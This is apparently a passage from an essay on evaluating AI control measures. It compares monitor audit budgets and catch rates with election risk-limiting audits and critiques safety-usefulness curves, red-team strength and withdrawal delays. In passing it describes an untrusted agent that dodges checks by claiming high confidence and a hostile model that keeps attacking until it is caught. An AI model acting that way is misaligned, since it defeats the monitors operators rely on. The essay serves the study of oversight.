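DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that eight language models used very different thresholds for escalating decisions. They gave the models decisions such as loan approvals, with a signal of how accurate a prediction would be, and measured the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, which is the right threshold if an error costs about twice as much as a check, and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which implies a ratio of about 11. Telling GPT-5-mini in the prompt that an error costs four times as much as a check raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 76%, and also allowing it more reasoning raised that to 87%.

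The same approach can score an audit scheme. The table gives the net value, measured in audits, of auditing with the bell-curve monitor when there is one harmful action among 10,000 honest ones. For example, if stopping the harmful action is worth 1,000 audits, the net value of a 1% budget is 37% of 1,000 minus the 100 audits used.

| Audit budget | Stopping the harm is worth 200 audits | Worth 1,000 audits | Worth 10,000 audits |
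|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 128 | 1,370 |
| 1% | −26 | 272 | 3,620 |
| 10% | −847 | −236 | 6,640 |

Each column has a different best budget, so the recommendation depends on how many audits stopping the harm is worth, which the evaluation can't determine. The net figure also doesn't show how much harm gets through. When stopping the harm is worth 1,000 audits, catching 37% of harmful actions with 100 audits has almost the same net value as catching 28% with 10. An operator who can't tolerate a single successful harmful action would want to know the catch rate as well.

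If the agent is untrusted, a monitor would have to estimate p, because the agent could avoid checks by claiming to be confident.

### Fixing the acceptable risk

In a risk-limiting audit, election officials fix the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result (the risk limit) and let the number of ballots they check vary. They compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine count until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand.

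The workload depends on how close the race was. In the simplest version, officials compare individual ballots with the machine's record of each one. A misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so if the announced winner really lost, the share of misread ballots must be at least half the margin. To meet a 5% risk limit, officials need enough matching ballots, n, that

(1 − margin/2)ⁿ ≤ 5%.

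In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide audit of this type, for a Senate race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million out of about 10 million ballots, or about 12% (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026). The formula gives 49 ballots for a 12% margin and about 6,000 for a 0.1% margin.

Many states audit batches of ballots, which takes more counting, but the workload still varies. Georgia set a 5% risk limit for both its July 2025 runoff and its May 2026 primary. Officials counted 282 batches for the runoff (Americus Times-Recorder, *Georgia's 2025 PSC runoff RLA confirms accurate vote count*, 2025) and 706 for the primary, where the audit covered two races (The Georgia Virtue, *Raffensperger Says Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*). In the state's first risk-limiting audit, of the 2020 presidential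 race, officials counted every vote by hand (Scanlan, *Statewide audit results reaffirm Biden winner in Georgia*, 2020).

Other rules fix how many ballots are checked. Wyoming required a hand count of 5% of ballots in certain races in 2026, and Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that one county traced all ten of its discrepancies to the people counting. Pennsylvania counties check 2% of ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer, and the state adds a risk-limiting audit, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). A fixed share is easier to plan for, but it may be excessive in a landslide and too small in a close race.

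A control evaluation could follow the same rule by fixing the share of harmful actions that may get through. With the bell-curve monitor, catching 95% of harmful actions takes an audit budget of 36%, and catching 99% takes 63%. An operator can see more easily from these figures than from "37% at a 1% budget" that the monitor isn't good enough for a dangerous task.

Election audits can rely on a small sample because a few misread ballots rarely change the winner. A sample is also enough for a learning agent comparing two options. It is less adequate when a single action could be catastrophic, as it would be in a race that one ballot could decide.

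Election officials draw ballots at random, but a monitor's catch rate varies with the attack, so an estimate of the workload needed for a given risk is only as reliable as the red team's attacks. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* raises a related doubt about legal limits on AI risk. It predicts that developers will run risks far above anything a regulator would knowingly accept. If a developer then reported a risk below the legal limit, the most likely explanation would be a mistaken risk assessment.

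### Can the curve improve without making anyone safer?

Researchers often plot the highest safety their safeguards achieve at each level of usefulness, and treat a higher curve as progress. *The Changing North Star of AI Control* argues that these curves are becoming a metric that researchers can improve and publish without getting much better at catching a hostile model in real use. The essay compares them with a measure from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers spent a long time improving that measure without getting closer to understanding the models.

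The essay's main example is the delay between an audit finding a problem and the developer withdrawing the model. The developer may need weeks to investigate, escalate the case and get legal advice, and the model keeps working during that time. The essay proposes measuring how long a harmful model stays in use.

The delay between the first catch and the model's withdrawal can greatly affect how many attacks succeed. Suppose a model attacks once a day, audits stop 37% of the attacks, and the rest succeed. On average, 1.7 attacks succeed before the first catch. If the developer then takes three weeks to withdraw the model, another 13.2 succeed, for a total of about 15. Raising the catch rate to 50% would lower the total to 11.5. Cutting the delay to one week instead would lower it to 6.1 without changing the curve.

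Usefulness can be misleading too, because evaluators measure it on honest runs. A developer that caught its model attempting serious harm might withdraw the model for months and add costly safeguards before using it again, and the usefulness score doesn't include that loss.

A weak red team can also make the curve look better. Kaur suggests testing a red team on a model known to have the dangerous ability and estimating how often the same methods would succeed against an acceptable model. If a red team beats 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones, a single failed campaign is nine times as likely against strong safeguards as against weak ones. If it beats 90% of weak safeguards and 85% of strong ones, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely, so it is weak evidence of which type the team faced.

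Redwood Research defends the curve for cases where developers actually trade safety against usefulness. For example, a developer may take the risks seriously but be unable to slow down much, perhaps because a reckless competitor is close behind. Or a company's staff may be able to demand safety measures of their choice, up to some total loss of usefulness. In both cases, somebody picks the measures that add the most safety per unit of usefulness lost, so a higher curve leads to safer decisions. Thinking this way also discourages researchers from proposing safeguards that reduce usefulness too much to be practical.

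The curve is much less predictive when pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. Developers may then adopt whatever satisfies worried employees, persuades an outside assessor's audience or complies with a specific law. How easily outsiders can understand and verify a measure may matter more than how much safety it adds. Redwood Research expects both kinds of situation.

The criticism is a good reason to report response times and the strength of the red team, but neither can replace the curve. A developer that withdrew a model within an hour of the first catch would still need to know how many attacks would succeed before that catch. With results at many budgets, readers can also look up the safety at their own budget, subtract their own penalty for each audit, or find how many audits they need to keep risk at a level they accept.

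### What to state

Readers could compare an audit result with a query result much more easily if both reports gave:

- what one check covers, such as a single command or a whole episode, and how long it takes
- the number of checks and the total number of actions, with honest and harmful actions counted separately where evaluators know which is which
- the counts behind every rate, a 95% interval, and the number of independent attacks or training runs
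- results at several budgets, alongside those from the same number of random checks
- who answered, and how often they were wrong on cases with a known answer
- whether an answer stopped the action, changed the agent's later behaviour or did both, and how soon
- completed tasks and harmful actions as separate totals, with the number of attempts at harm that the score covers
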